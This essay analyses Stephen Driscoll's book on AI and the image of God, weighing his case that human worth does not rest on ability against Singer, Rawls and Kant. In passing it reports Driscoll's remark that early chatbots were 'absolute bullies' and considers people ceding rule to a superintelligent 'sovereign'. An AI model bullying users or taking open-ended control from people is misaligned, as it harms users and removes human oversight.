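# Stephen Driscoll on the image of God and human uniqueness in the age of AI

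## Driscoll, his book and his prediction about machine intelligence

The image of God, or *imago Dei*, is the status that the first chapter of Genesis gives to human beings. Theologians dispute its meaning, but Christians have long used it to explain why people matter morally and what sets them apart from other animals. If machines come to reason, write and invent better than people do, it will be harder to base human worth on those abilities. The Australian university minister Stephen Driscoll fully expects machines to overtake people in intelligence, creativity and economic usefulness. In *Made in Our Image* (2024), he argues that Christians can avoid this difficulty because God gives people their worth, and they keep it even when machines surpass them.

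### The author and the book

Driscoll works at the Australian National University in Canberra for the Australian Fellowship of Evangelical Students (AFES), which trains Christian students and tries to convert others. In *The traumatic implications of artificial intelligence*, a 2024 episode of the podcast The Pastor's Heart, the host introduces him as a minister to postgraduates and academics. His publisher, Matthias Media, says he studied at Moore College, a theological college in Sydney, and at two of the city's universities, and has worked in investing at a few banks. He became interested in AI in about 2008, when he began reading the warnings of the physicist Stephen Hawking and the computer scientist Bill Joy, and the optimistic forecasts of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He has long read about the field and closely observes how students use the technology, but he is not an AI researcher.

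The book came out in 2024 and won the Australian Christian Book of the Year award in August 2025. In SparkLit's *2025 Australian Christian Book of the Year* (2025), the judges called it "realistic and fearless". Their criteria include originality, style and design as well as the author's competence, so the prize is only weak evidence that the book's argument is sound.

Driscoll offers few practical tips because they would date quickly, as an early internet book that taught readers to search with Yahoo would have. He wants a framework that outlasts the products. One of his models is a group of Amish in Pennsylvania who asked whether radio and television would stop people visiting each other. The group turned both down because neighbours who don't visit can't look after one another. They could decide this without forecasting what television would do to American civic life. Matt Smith, who reviewed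 the book for The Gospel Coalition Australia and also works for AFES, considers this approach the book's greatest strength.

Driscoll takes his framework from four stages of the Bible's story, with a chapter on each: creation, sin, the cross and the new creation. The creation chapter, chapter 3, "Identity implosion", contains his argument about human worth. The chapter on sin discusses the power that AI gives to people who will misuse it. In the chapter on the cross, Driscoll asks whether AI could destroy humanity and raises the unusual worry that a truly righteous machine might condemn us. The chapter on the new creation compares the promise of health, wealth and freedom through AI with the Christian hope of life with God.

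He insists on using all four stages because any one alone gives a one-sided answer. A Christian who thinks only about sin will find endless reasons to fear a new technology, and one who thinks only about human creativity will find endless reasons to welcome it. His example is load-bearing construction, which nobody could sensibly be for or against in general, since in the Bible it was used for Noah's ark, the tower of Babel and the cross.

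Reviewers disagree about how well the scheme works. Daniel Lowe (2026), in *Stephen Driscoll*, admires the first two chapters, on the technology, and thinks the chapter on sin is the best, but he finds that by the last two stages AI has become a backdrop to an evangelistic talk. Smith found the chapter on the cross unclear, while Stephen McAlpine, in a review also titled *Made In Our Image*, calls it the highlight. The disagreement matters little for the question of human worth, because most of the argument about it is in the creation chapter.

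### Scripture above reason

In the opening chapter, which is part of the book's free sample, Driscoll asks whether readers will follow reason, tradition, experience, intuition or Scripture first. He openly chooses Scripture as the authority for his framework. He keeps a place for the other four but gives the Bible "the first and final word", even where reason or experience seems to contradict it. In support he cites 2 Timothy 3:16–17, which says that Scripture equips believers for every good work, and 2 Peter 1:3, which says that God has given them all they need for life and godliness.

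A reader who does not share Driscoll's faith will notice that his argument is circular, since biblical passages cannot establish the Bible's authority for someone who doubts it. Such a reader can still get a good deal from the book, but has to separate the claims that depend on faith from those that don't. Anyone can weigh the evidence on whether machines will outdo people, and much of Driscoll's case against basing human worth on ability also takes no faith to follow. But his claim that God gives people their worth depends on Genesis being true, and under his rule neither reason nor experience could overturn it.

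Accepting the Bible's authority doesn't settle every question either. The Bible never mentions neural networks, so readers have to reason from the text to the machine, and they can reason badly. The theologian Charles Sherlock (2026), in *Stephen Driscoll*, affirms the "ultimate authority" of Scripture in faith and life but thinks that Driscoll reads biblical texts too easily and sets aside large parts of the canon. One of his examples is Driscoll's treatment of the image of God in chapter 3. Because both men accept Scripture's authority, appealing to it cannot end their disagreement.

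### A definition of intelligence that leaves out personhood

Driscoll predicts that machines will overtake people in intelligence, so he has to define intelligence. He starts with the *Concise Oxford English Dictionary* but finds its definitions circular. It defines intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills, knowledge as information and skills, and information as facts or knowledge. He keeps only the verbs "acquire" and "apply".

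For Driscoll, an intelligent person, animal or computer learns about the world and uses what it has learned to solve problems. Being good at learning means taking in complex information quickly and accurately. A database does this, and a calculator applies knowledge to sums, but he counts neither as intelligent because each has only one of the two abilities. Intelligence comes in degrees, and it rises with the complexity and variety of the knowledge and the problems. An artificial intelligence is something that meets this description and did not arise naturally.

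The need to do both separates modern AI from older software. In Centre for Christian Living's *Podcast episode 122* (2024), Driscoll describes the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 as a mass of rules written by programmers, plus enough processing power to try a vast number of moves. The computer applied knowledge that people had supplied. In a neural network, a training process adjusts the connections between artificial neurons until the results improve. Driscoll illustrates the difference with addition. A network could begin by memorising sums, but its memory could not hold them all, so to get further it has to arrive at a method that works for any pair of numbers. He thinks that a large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, has picked up millions of such small principles, some about punctuation or tone and some about calculus.

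In a footnote to the definition, Driscoll tells readers versed in the philosophy of mind that he is leaving out "any notion of personhood or consciousness". The rest of his argument depends on this exclusion, which allows him to call a machine intelligent, even far more intelligent than its owner, without calling it a person. He told The Pastor's Heart that some people had responded to AI by insisting that it can't possibly be intelligent or creative, because they had tied their identity to being both. They then have to concede more with each new model, whereas Driscoll can accept from the start that machines are intelligent. But this means he needs grounds other than intelligence for anything he wants to deny to machines, and he has to argue separately about whether a machine could be a person.

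The footnote also resolves much of an inconsistency that Diane Hockridge (2024) identifies in the book in her review *Should we fear AI?*. She notes that Driscoll describes AI in one place as "us (humans)" without the limited brains and erratic memories, and in another as closer to a "smart calculator" than to a human person. These descriptions are compatible if the first is about ability and the second about personhood. "Smart calculator" is still an unfortunate phrase, since a calculator isn't intelligent at all by Driscoll's own definition.

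### Why he expected machines to overtake people

Driscoll writes in chapter 3 that humans will soon be "the species ranked between computers and dolphins" (quoted in AP's *Book review*, 2024). The opening chapter gives some of his reasons, which are informal. He recalls three exchanges with AI systems that persuaded him.

In one, he told a neural network only that he was born in the southern hemisphere and grew up near an airport and a busy port, and asked it to guess where he grew up. It correctly placed him near Port Botany in Sydney. In another, he talked to an AI for an afternoon and then asked it to guess which of the sixteen Myers-Briggs personality types he was, and it guessed correctly. In the third, he used his own analogies and definitions to explain an intricate view of his that he had never seen in print. The system followed his explanation and raised objections that sharpened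 his thinking.

These examples are weak evidence, because Driscoll picked the moments that convinced him and gives no count of the failures. A random guess would get his personality type right about one time in sixteen, and guessing a common type would succeed more often. The conversation about his own view is the strongest evidence because it fits his definition best, since the system had to take in something new and then do something useful with it. But only Driscoll can judge how new the view was or how good the objections were.

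He puts more weight on the rate of improvement. When he wrote in early 2024, AI was still erratic and sometimes "comically stupid", but he thought it was probably only a hint of what two, three or five years would bring. He knew such hopes had failed before. Interest in AI collapsed in the late 1960s and again in the late 1980s, when expectations had exceeded results.

Driscoll also describes a machine that would count as extremely intelligent, and his prediction can be measured against it. In his example, a physicist explains a new theorem in quantum string theory to a laptop. The laptop correctly answers 30 precise follow-up questions, which shows the physicist that it understands the theorem. The physicist then asks it to apply the theory to black holes, and it gets this right on the first attempt. In 2024 Driscoll judged the technology "far short of this".

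### What has happened since

By 2026 he was speaking with more confidence. On *Silicon Spiritualities*, a podcast from the evangelical network The Gospel Coalition, host Christopher Watkin asked him about a new father who reads that an AI has passed the bar exam. Driscoll replied that machines would become more intelligent, creative and economically useful than people, and that he didn't know whether his own children would ever be smarter than the AI around them.

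Driscoll pointed out that AI systems could already win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. He had also seen the mood change on campus. From 2023 to 2025, students used AI and laughed at its output. In 2026, he said, students in many disciplines could give AI an assignment and get a perfect score on almost everything. This is a minister's impression rather than a study of marks, though he is well placed to form it.

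His other evidence was a graph from METR, an organisation that measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long each task would take a person. Driscoll described this length rising from three seconds to four hours at a given success rate, and he asked what would happen when a click of a button replaced 40 hours of an expert's time.

Driscoll's imagined laptop has to understand and apply a brand new theory, which is harder than solving Olympiad problems or student assignments, whose answers somebody already knows. The medals and marks he cited in 2026 fit his forecast that machines would keep improving, but they do not settle whether any system could pass this harder test.

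His favourite example of creativity is older. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat a champion at the board game Go, helped by move 37, which commentators first took for a mistake. Go has too many possible positions for brute calculation, so Driscoll thinks the program needed intuition, pattern recognition or creativity, and he doesn't much mind which word people use. McAlpine notes that a successor later beat that version of AlphaGo by 100 games to nil.

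The forecast about economic usefulness is the least well supported. Driscoll relies mainly on an analogy with horses, whose numbers in America fell by about 80 per cent after the motor car arrived, because cars replaced them at the one job most of them did. He fears that AI could do the same to people, though he allows that in some occupations they may work alongside it. He has also widened the forecast. In *Stephen Driscoll*, Michael Collie (2026), whose organisation SparkLit gave the book its prize, quotes a passage telling readers whose work requires them to "show empathy or wield a hammer" that they have a decent chance of keeping it. In the conversation with Watkin, Driscoll expected robots to take jobs in the physical trades as well.

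## Why Driscoll rejects ability as the basis of human worth

If Driscoll's forecast is right, people may soon be unable to count on being the best at any mental or manual skill. He thinks this will badly shake how they see themselves but won't change how much they matter. His reasoning is easier to follow if we separate three ideas that he often conflates.

### Worth, identity and uniqueness

Worth is how much a being matters morally, as distinct from what it can do. Identity is a person's answer to the question "Who am I?" Human uniqueness is whatever sets humans apart from animals and machines. An accountant who loses her job to software may no longer be sure who she is, but she matters as much as she did before. If dolphins turned out to write poetry, humans would lose one claim to uniqueness, but hurting a human would still be just as wrong.

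Driscoll moves quickly between identity, uniqueness and value. On The Pastor's Heart, he began with the host's identity, turned to what is special and unique about him, and then asked how he differs from animals and machines. Later he said that people who don't believe in God are losing more and more of what makes them feel "special and unique and valuable".

The meaning of "identity" also shifts in the book. In The Daily Declaration's *The Important New Book Helping Christians Make Sense of AI* (2024), Akos Balogh quotes Driscoll as writing that our identity "doesn't just flow from our intelligence", where "just" allows intelligence to be part of who someone is. In a stricter line on page 65, which a minister quotes in *Book Review of "Made in Our Image"* (2026), Driscoll writes that "identity flows from God, not from within". The two lines are consistent if the first is about self-understanding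 and the second is about worth. On that reading, a woman's mathematical ability can be a large part of who she is, but it doesn't add to her worth.

Driscoll joins the three ideas because he believes God settles all of them at once by making people in his image. But AI affects them differently. If a machine can write good sonnets, humans are no longer the only ones who can, and a poet may find that depressing. Whether it lowers the poet's worth depends on what human worth is based on.

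### An identity crisis older than AI

In Driscoll's account, AI arrives late in a centuries-long decline in people's certainty about who they are. He told the Centre for Christian Living about a man of an earlier age who knew his God and his country, and knew his job because his surname was Baker and his family had always baked. Speaking to Watkin, he said that people had moved away from national pride for good reasons as well as bad, and that many have no faith to tell them who they are. They can be goths, skaters or fans of Japanese television, but he considers none of these identities durable.

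At the same time, he thinks, Western culture has made identity more important than ever. He sees the search for it in every second Disney film. The Centre's interviewer, Peter Orr, recalled the book's example of airlines, which once advertised their safety, later their comfort, and now advertise the type of person who flies with them. Driscoll partly blames prosperity, because people with enough food, shelter and safety have time to wonder who they are.

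Many of them, he says, have settled on competence, the idea that you are what you can do. In *Tech wise*, Ayre (2024) says the book traces this habit to the theory of evolution and argues that, once the theory became the dominant account of human origins, people justified their supremacy over animals by their greater ability and creativity. AI then brings what Driscoll calls three threats to identity, because machines will be more intelligent, more creative and more economically useful than people. This also threatens artists who never cared about being clever. In a passage quoted by AP, the book ranks humans between computers and dolphins, "Smarter than dolphins but dumber than our phones."

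Baker is a surprising hero for Driscoll's story because his identity was his job. Driscoll seems to value that Baker inherited this identity from his family and would have kept it even if his bread was terrible, but Driscoll says little about the sons who hated baking.

Sherlock doubts that Western culture is focused on identity, and he says the book's depiction of unbelievers doesn't match his own non-churchgoing friends, who live worthwhile and thoughtful lives. Driscoll's evidence is thin enough to leave room for this doubt, since films and advertisements show what sells. Driscoll also told the Centre that the lack of durable identities is contributing to a crisis in young people's mental health. His opening chapter reports that 44.2 per cent of American high-school students felt lasting sadness or hopelessness in 2021, up from 26.1 per cent in 2004, but there he mainly attributes the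 decline to technology, especially social media. Weak identities may have made it worse, though the figures can't show that.

Sherlock's objection weakens Driscoll's cultural history more than his moral argument. Even if most people rarely think about their identity, they could still be wrong about why human beings matter.

### Humanity of the gaps

One way to respond to the three threats is to look for something machines still can't do and make that the mark of being human. Watkin and Collie both call this a "humanity of the gaps". The phrase adapts "God of the gaps", an old name for the mistake of using God to explain whatever science has not yet explained. Watkin recalls that some nineteenth-century Christians did this, and that their God shrank as science advanced. People who define humanity by what animals and technology cannot do face the same problem. Collie's candidates for the human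 mark include wisdom, creativity, sarcasm and morality. Driscoll compared the habit to keeping AI in a sealed box that it constantly bursts out of.

The comparison is a good reason not to rest human uniqueness on whatever machines currently fail to do. It has less force against theories of worth, because a theory of worth need not claim that humans are unique. Someone who thinks that people matter because they can suffer already believes that dogs can suffer too, and if a machine could suffer, she would care about it as well. Her view doesn't depend on finding a gap in what machines can do. Collie says that AI brings crisis to people with a "utilitarian view of humanity". That is true if he means people who value others for their usefulness, but much less clearly true of utilitarian philosophers, who care about happiness and suffering.

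### The argument against the ability view

Driscoll's real target is the ability view, on which a being's worth depends on its mental or practical abilities. He never sets out his case against it formally in his interviews. The following is a reconstruction from them and from the passages that reviewers quote:

1. If a being's worth rests on its ability, then a being with more ability has more worth.
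2. Machines will have more ability than people.
3. So if worth rests on ability, machines will have more worth than people.
4. But people will lose no worth when machines overtake them, and no machine will outrank them.
5. So worth does not rest on ability.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The second half of step 4 is necessary because people could keep all their current worth and still matter less than something new.

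A defender of the ability view can reject the first step. The American philosopher John Rawls did so in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), using the idea of a range property, which a thing has fully if it falls within a certain range. Every point inside a circle, for example, is equally inside it, however close to the edge. For Rawls, the property that entitles people to equal justice is the capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of a good life. Everyone who has at least the required minimum of this capacity counts equally, even if some people have more of it.

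On this view, a brilliant machine could at most have the same worth as everyone else above the threshold, so Driscoll's argument fails against Rawls. But a defender of the threshold has to explain why a small difference in ability matters enormously at the line while a huge difference above it doesn't matter at all. Some human beings may also fall below the line.

Step 2 is plausible for the abilities that Driscoll discusses. Chris Krycho, a software engineer with a theology degree, would still object to putting everyone on one scale. In Christianity Today's *Don't Conflate Intelligence with Value* (2025), he argues that whether elephants are more intelligent than dolphins depends on the task, since an elephant can't hunt fish by echolocation and a dolphin can't pick fruit with its nose. "Between computers and dolphins" is therefore a loose description, but a machine that beat people at nearly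 every task would still be a problem for the ability view. The bigger problem with step 2 is that some philosophers tie worth to capacities that no exam measures.

### What Peter Singer actually holds

Driscoll's example of the ability view is the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. He told Watkin that Singer ties moral importance to what people can do and how conscious they are of doing it. On this view, people differ in moral value according to age, capability and disability, and some may matter less than an animal. Driscoll then asked whether we would all be like ants next to a far more competent AI.

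Part of this summary is accurate. In *Speciesism and moral status*, Singer (2009) argues that we should replace the belief that all human life has equal value with a graduated view that also covers animals. He reasons that people usually justify humans' higher status by their superior minds, but the minds of some people with profound intellectual disabilities are not superior to those of many animals.

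But Driscoll leaves out the capacity that matters most to Singer: sentience, the ability to feel pleasure and pain. In his 1970s essay *All Animals are Equal*, Singer observes that people differ in intellect, moral capacity and almost everything else, so a demand for equality could not be justified if it depended on people actually being equal. He asks instead for equal consideration of interests, regardless of intellect, and holds that only a being that can suffer or enjoy things has interests.

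Mental sophistication matters to Singer's view of killing. In an FAQ that Progress Pond reposted, he defines a person as a being that can anticipate the future and have wants for it. He holds that killing such a being is generally a greater wrong than killing one with no sense of existing over time. Even here, the difference depends on self-awareness rather than skill at law or chess.

On Singer's theory, a program that passes every exam but feels nothing has no interests and can't be wronged. Driscoll believes that machines feel nothing. If he is right, Singer's theory ranks every human being who can feel, and every mouse, above the cleverest AI. The comparison with ants becomes a worry only if a machine can feel and plan for its own future. A graduated view might well rank such a machine above us, but Driscoll's forecast about intelligence doesn't show that any machine will have both abilities.

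Singer is a problem for step 4 as well. Driscoll assumes that people cannot lose worth or rank by being outdone, which a consistent believer in the ability view will deny. To that opponent, Driscoll is assuming what he set out to prove. Krycho supplies some of the missing support by pointing out that if duties followed intelligence, we would owe less to a person with dementia than to a brilliant composer, which Krycho calls perverse. Most people would agree, and those who also talk as if intelligence made humans valuable have to give up one belief or the other. Singer already accepts the unpleasant consequences of the ability view, so the argument is better at exposing an inconsistency in ordinary opinion than at refuting him.

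### The newborn and the injured adult

Watkin gave Driscoll the case of Nate, a father in hospital at two in the morning, holding his newborn daughter, Ellie. Nate reads on his phone that an AI has passed the bar exam and the medical boards in the same week, and wonders whether Ellie is as valuable as the machine. Driscoll, who has small children himself, first said that Nate should get some sleep.

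The headline changes less than Nate thinks. Even before AI existed, any law student could have beaten Ellie at the bar exam, and nobody concluded that law students matter more than babies. Newborns were already a counterexample to measuring worth by present performance, whatever happens with technology. AI does undermine the reassuring reply that Ellie will some day be cleverer than the machine. Rawls doesn't need that reply, because he counts infants on the grounds that they have the capacity for moral life before they develop it, so Ellie only has to be on her way to the minimum he requires.

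Singer would also tell Nate that his daughter matters more than an unfeeling machine, since she can suffer and it can't. But Singer's account of why it would be wrong to kill her is harder to accept. In a passage from *Practical Ethics* reproduced in Skeptic Ink's *Freethought #Fridayreads* (2014), he dismisses a baby's helplessness and innocence as irrelevant and concludes that "the grounds for not killing persons do not apply to newborn infants". In his FAQ, Singer adds that killing a newborn is still almost always terrible, mostly because it greatly wrongs parents who love the child. Nate would presumably want it to be wrong for Ellie's sake. Driscoll disagrees with Singer most deeply on this point, which does not depend on AI.

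Watkin's other case is harder for secular views. He imagines an injury that leaves him unable to speak, think or move his limbs. If the damage is permanent, he has no prospect of meeting any minimum standard of ability, and Rawls admitted that people who have permanently lost the relevant capacity might present a difficulty. For Singer, much would depend on whether the patient could still feel anything. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), the philosopher Jeff McMahan lists newborns and people with severe brain damage among the beings whose moral status is arguably lower than ours.

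Watkin says that many accounts of humanity would put such a patient on the borderline, but a Christian account would not, because his humanity never came from speech or thought. This is an advantage for anyone who is sure that the patient matters as much as his doctors. Krycho describes an older Christian argument for the same conclusion, which separates the general human capacity for reason from an individual's ability to use it. On this view, newborns and people with late-stage dementia belong to a reasoning kind even when they can't reason. A critic will ask why one being should get credit for what others of its kind can do.

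### Whether this leads to God

Even if Driscoll is right that worth doesn't depend on being the most able, the Christian answer he presents, that identity comes from God and not from within, is not the only alternative. Singer argued for equal consideration of interests despite unequal abilities, without appealing to God.

The best-known secular alternative comes from Immanuel Kant, who distinguished price from dignity in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A thing has a price if something else can replace it as an equivalent, and it has dignity if it is above all price. If software drafts contracts for a few cents, the price of a lawyer's work will fall, but the lawyer's dignity won't change. Kant believed in God, but this argument doesn't rest on Genesis, and it addresses AI's threat to people's economic usefulness about as directly as Driscoll's does.

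Kant is less help with the hospital cases. He bases dignity on the capacity to act on moral principles that one gives oneself, which newborns don't yet have and Watkin's patient has lost. That capacity is a kind of ability, even if having more of it earns no extra dignity. A secular thinker who wants to include every human being could appeal to membership of the species instead. Singer replies that a mere difference of species cannot settle moral status. In *Speciesism and the idea of equality* (1978), Bonnie Steinbock defended a special concern for severely disabled people, arguing in part that we can imagine having been born with such a disability but not having been born a monkey. This explains the concern rather well, but it is less clear that it justifies it.

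So Driscoll can fairly say that his view protects everyone in these cases and that its best-known rivals struggle to. That gives people who already believe in equal human worth a reason to hope he is right, but it doesn't show that he is. He also argues from history. Citing the historian Tom Holland's *Dominion*, he told Watkin that the Nazis hated the idea of radical human equality and blamed it on the apostle Paul. If Holland is right, Christianity did much to spread the belief. But people can have good reasons for a belief that differ from their ancestors' reasons, and Singer disagrees with the Nazis on this point because he counts equal pain equally whatever the sufferer's race.

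In *Ethics and the New Animal Liberation Movement* (1985), Singer retells a story from the reformer Henry Salt. When Salt raised the subject of vegetarianism with a distinguished science teacher at Eton, the teacher asked whether animals weren't sent to us for food. Singer blames this attitude partly on Genesis 1:26–28, the same verses Driscoll chose when Watkin asked which Bible passage had most helped him think about AI.

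## The image of God as a status and a task

Genesis 1:26–28 comes at the climax of the Bible's opening account of creation. God decides to make human beings in his image and after his likeness, and to give them dominion over the fish, the birds, the livestock and all the earth. He creates them male and female, blesses them, and tells them to multiply, fill the earth and subdue it. Driscoll finds the source of human worth in these verses.

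Driscoll finds both a status and a task in the passage. He told Watkin that people desperate to work out who they are already have an identity that existed before they did, a gift from God that they don't have to establish themselves. The status comes with the task of bringing order to the world. According to McAlpine, the book's creation chapter describes a calling to live under God's rule, to fill and subdue the creation, and to be "sub-creators", which is why Christians can't simply ignore new technology.

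The status comes before the task, which matters to Driscoll's argument. When God gives people his image, they haven't yet done anything, so they can't have earned it and can't lose it when a machine outperforms them. But the status and the task may be more closely connected than this suggests. In the English Standard Version, which Driscoll uses, God says "And let them have dominion". The New International Version has "so that they may rule", which makes ruling the purpose of the image, and the Hebrew allows either. Even in the New International Version, God appoints people before they rule. But if he gave them the status for the sake of the task, the possibility that something else might take over the task is more worrying.

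The verses also never mention worth, so Driscoll has to infer it. Genesis 9:6 supports the inference, because God forbids murder there on the grounds that he made people in his own image. By then humanity has behaved badly enough to bring on the flood, so the image evidently doesn't depend on good conduct either.

### Babel, Abraham and the choice of the weak

Driscoll supports his reading by comparing Genesis 11 and 12. In 11:4 the people of Babel plan a city and a tower, hoping to "make a name" for themselves, and God stops them. In 12:2 God promises to make Abraham a great nation and, as Watkin points out, to make his name great, so Abraham receives as a gift what the builders had tried to produce.

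*Artificial Intelligence in the City of God*, a 2026 essay from the Theopolis Institute, an American Christian study centre, argues that the builders' main offence was not wanting to disperse, although God had told people to fill the earth. On this reading, they were avoiding the task as well as trying to create the status for themselves. The two explanations are compatible, since both motives appear in the same verse.

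Driscoll sees the same pattern throughout the Bible. God chooses Israel over Persia, Greece and Rome, David over Saul, and the disciples over the Pharisees. These examples are good evidence that the God of the Bible doesn't assign roles on merit, but they do little to show that every human being has worth, because in each of them God chooses some people over others. Driscoll has to go back to Genesis 1 to support universal worth, because there God gives his image to humanity before there are any nations to choose between.

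### What belongs to everyone and what belongs to Christians

Driscoll believes that all human beings have worth because they bear God's image, and that Christians have a further identity. On The Pastor's Heart, he suggested that the New Testament puts less emphasis on the image than on God's love for unworthy people, whom he chose and died for. He added that God adopts them into his family and makes them more like Christ. Orr made this distinction more clearly in the Centre for Christian Living interview, saying that Christians are children of God, while human beings in general bear God's image.

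The host of The Pastor's Heart asked what it is to be human, and much of Driscoll's answer described what it is to be a Christian. The difference matters to people outside the church, because an atheist who loses her job to software can't rely on being God's adopted child unless she comes to faith. On Driscoll's view, she still has her full worth whether or not she believes in it, as does a newborn who can't believe anything yet.

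Driscoll follows Holland in tracing the Christian belief in equality to Galatians 3:28, where Paul writes that there is neither Jew nor Greek, neither slave nor free, no male and female, because his readers are all one in Christ Jesus. Paul is addressing baptised believers, and two verses earlier he calls them sons of God through faith. The verse therefore directly supports the Christian identity, but it supports the equal worth of all human beings only indirectly, by implying that ancestry, rank and sex give nobody a better claim on God. Driscoll seems to recognise that he needs more than this, since he immediately told Watkin that the idea goes back to the first page of the Bible.

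### Three readings of the image

Genesis doesn't explain what the image consists of. Dorobantu (2022), in *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes three main answers and asks how human-level AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at everything they do, would challenge each one. Dorobantu is a theologian in Amsterdam and a keen Go player, and AlphaGo's victory shook him.

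The traditional answer is that the image is a capacity, usually reason. Many early theologians, following Aristotle, thought reason distinguished people from animals. Biologists have since found at least the beginnings of most human mental capacities in other species, and Dorobantu reports that few now hold this view. Human-level AI would weaken it further, because machines would reason at least as well as people.

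Andy Bannister, a host of Solas' *Evangelism in the Age of AI*, suggested to Driscoll that Christians should never have equated the image with intelligence, since they believe in angels, who are intelligent but don't bear it. A defender of the capacity reading could deny that angels lack the image. Thomas Aquinas, who located the image in the intellect, concluded that angels are, strictly speaking, more in God's image than people are. By the same reasoning, a machine with a true intellect superior to ours would also be more in God's image than we are.

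The functional reading treats the image of God as an office. Peoples of the ancient Near East called a king the image of a god because he exercised the god's authority on earth, and in Genesis God gives that position to the whole human race. Dorobantu includes election, God's choice of human beings for the role, in this reading. Human-level AI threatens the functional reading because a machine that governed the earth better than people do might seem to represent God better.

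On the relational reading, people reflect God in their loving relationships with him and with each other. Supporters cite the Christian belief that God is a Trinity of three persons in relationship, and the words "male and female" in verse 27. Machines that could form real relationships would undermine this reading. Dorobantu doubts that they will, partly because people seek each other out from need and risk getting hurt, while a machine with backup copies is practically invulnerable. He also expects AI to be too coldly rational for love. That second argument has become less convincing since December 2022, because chatbots learn from human writing and pick up the passions in it, and Driscoll told Solas that the early chatbots were "absolute bullies".

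The relational reading also shares the problems of the ability view if bearing the image means being good at relationships. That is itself an ability, and a man in a coma has lost most of it. The reading avoids these problems only if the image depends on God's relationship with people, whether or not they can respond. Dorobantu moves in this direction when he bases human dignity on a special relationship with God instead of on what people are like inside.

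Driscoll's view is closest to the part of the functional reading that concerns election. He told The Pastor's Heart that the image is more than intelligence and creativity, and he takes the task seriously without making anyone's status depend on doing it well. He also draws on the relational reading, and told Watkin that people have "relational capabilities that AI cannot have". This is odd, given that he warns against defining people by what machines can't do. He bases the claim on God's breathing life into Adam, which he thinks makes people persons and leaves machines as objects, so the claim depends on whether that argument works.

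Sherlock thinks the book's treatment of the image leaves out too much. It contrasts people with animals but never mentions what he calls "sixth day solidarity". In Genesis 1:24–31, God makes land animals and humans on the same day and gives both plants to eat. The book also doesn't discuss "male and female" until the appendix, although the relational reading draws heavily on those words.

Neither omission weakens Driscoll's case for human worth, since Genesis 1 gives the image only to human beings. But the first affects how people should understand dominion. People who remember that they are creatures too have less excuse for treating the creatures they rule as raw material. Emphasising this point would also have given Driscoll a better answer to Singer's complaint about these verses.

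### Whether a machine might rule the earth better

Watkin objected that if AI overtakes people in intelligence and creativity, it may also become better at having dominion, and it is unclear what that would mean for the image of God. Driscoll replied that God did not give people the role because they were the best at it. He said God didn't assess the angels' gardening skills and then decide that humans would do a better job.

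Humans have their status as God's image because God gave it to them, so a more capable machine could not take it from them by ability alone. An ambassador represents her country because her government appointed her, and a diplomat can't take her place just by being cleverer. In the same way, a machine that governed superbly would not become God's representative unless God made it one.

Governments do recall ambassadors, though, and in one of Driscoll's own examples, God similarly rejected Saul for disobedience after choosing him as king, and chose David instead. So being chosen protects people from losing the role to a better candidate, but not necessarily from losing it through failure. Dorobantu thinks humanity's record is disastrous, citing the suffering of animals on industrial farms and the heating of the atmosphere. Genesis 9:6 suggests people keep the image however badly they behave,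 but it is less clear whether they also keep the task.

Driscoll's reply also gives no guidance on what to do if a machine could rule better. Dorobantu can easily imagine people voluntarily handing over most of their power because the machines are so convenient. He uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between a "genie", which carries out commands, and a "sovereign", which governs with an open-ended mandate. A farmer who asks an AI when to irrigate is using a genie. She still decides what to grow and why, so she exercises dominion much as she would with a plough.

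Catholic teaching has long treated technology in this way. Amo Usanos and Farrugia (2026), in *Technology and Theology, as Artificial Intelligence Comes of Age*, explain that the Second Vatican Council, a meeting of Catholic bishops in the 1960s, saw technology as a means of carrying out the command to subdue the earth.

A sovereign would choose the goals as well. People might then live in great comfort as what Dorobantu calls the pets of a superintelligence, keeping their worth but losing their task. Whether they would be disobeying God depends on what he wants. If he mainly wants the earth ruled well, handing it to a better ruler could be responsible. But if he wants people to do the ruling, handing it over would be disobedient even if the superintelligence ruled better. Driscoll's reply to Watkin doesn't settle this, though his belief that God made people to work suggests he would call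 it disobedience.

Dorobantu answers that the task was always partly spiritual. He follows the Romanian Orthodox theologian Dumitru Stăniloae, who held that people have a priestly calling to raise the world up to God. A machine could not fulfil that calling by managing the world efficiently. People would therefore still have a task under any government, but it is very different from the rule over fish and livestock in Genesis 1.

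### Horses, plumbers and the point of working

Driscoll's biggest worry about AI and work is that people will be displaced as horses were. He told Watkin that the car was invented in the 1920s, which is about forty years too late. His figure of 80 per cent for the fall in American horse numbers is, if anything, too low, since the country had more than 20 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. Tractors caused much of the fall because many of these animals worked on farms.

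The comparison is misleading in one way, because horse numbers fell when owners stopped breeding animals they had no use for, and people aren't bred for work. Demand for human labour could still collapse, but it doesn't always do so when a machine masters the central task of a job. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that we should stop training radiologists, and programs soon began to match doctors at reading scans. Yet according to Campus Review's *How universities fit into the age of intelligent machines* (2025), radiologists' salaries have risen and their Australian college lists dozens of unfilled positions. Nine years of evidence from one profession can't show that the others are safe, however.

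In his book, Driscoll advised that the safest jobs are the "most relational or most physical", which Collie sums up as "Become a plumber." He has since weakened both claims. He expects robots in the physical trades, and he told Watkin that AI is very good at producing sentences that look sympathetic.

The Theopolis Institute essay describes a contest in May 2026 between an intern at the robotics company Figure AI and one of its humanoid robots. In ten hours the intern sorted 12,924 packages, just 192 more than the robot, and got blisters. Plumbing is much harder to automate than sorting packages, but a margin of 1.5 per cent is not very reassuring. Driscoll would agree with the essay's main objection, which is that holding such contests at all means conceding that human dignity depends partly on output.

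He would still regret the loss of the work, because he thinks God made people for it. In the book's free sample, Driscoll cites Genesis 2:5, where no plants have sprung up partly because there is nobody to work the ground. He imagines Eden as an unfinished garden. The need for work comes before the fall, humanity's first disobedience, so work can't be a punishment for it. He told Watkin that there would be something dangerous about giving up work to do nothing but worship, because God made people to worship him as they work.

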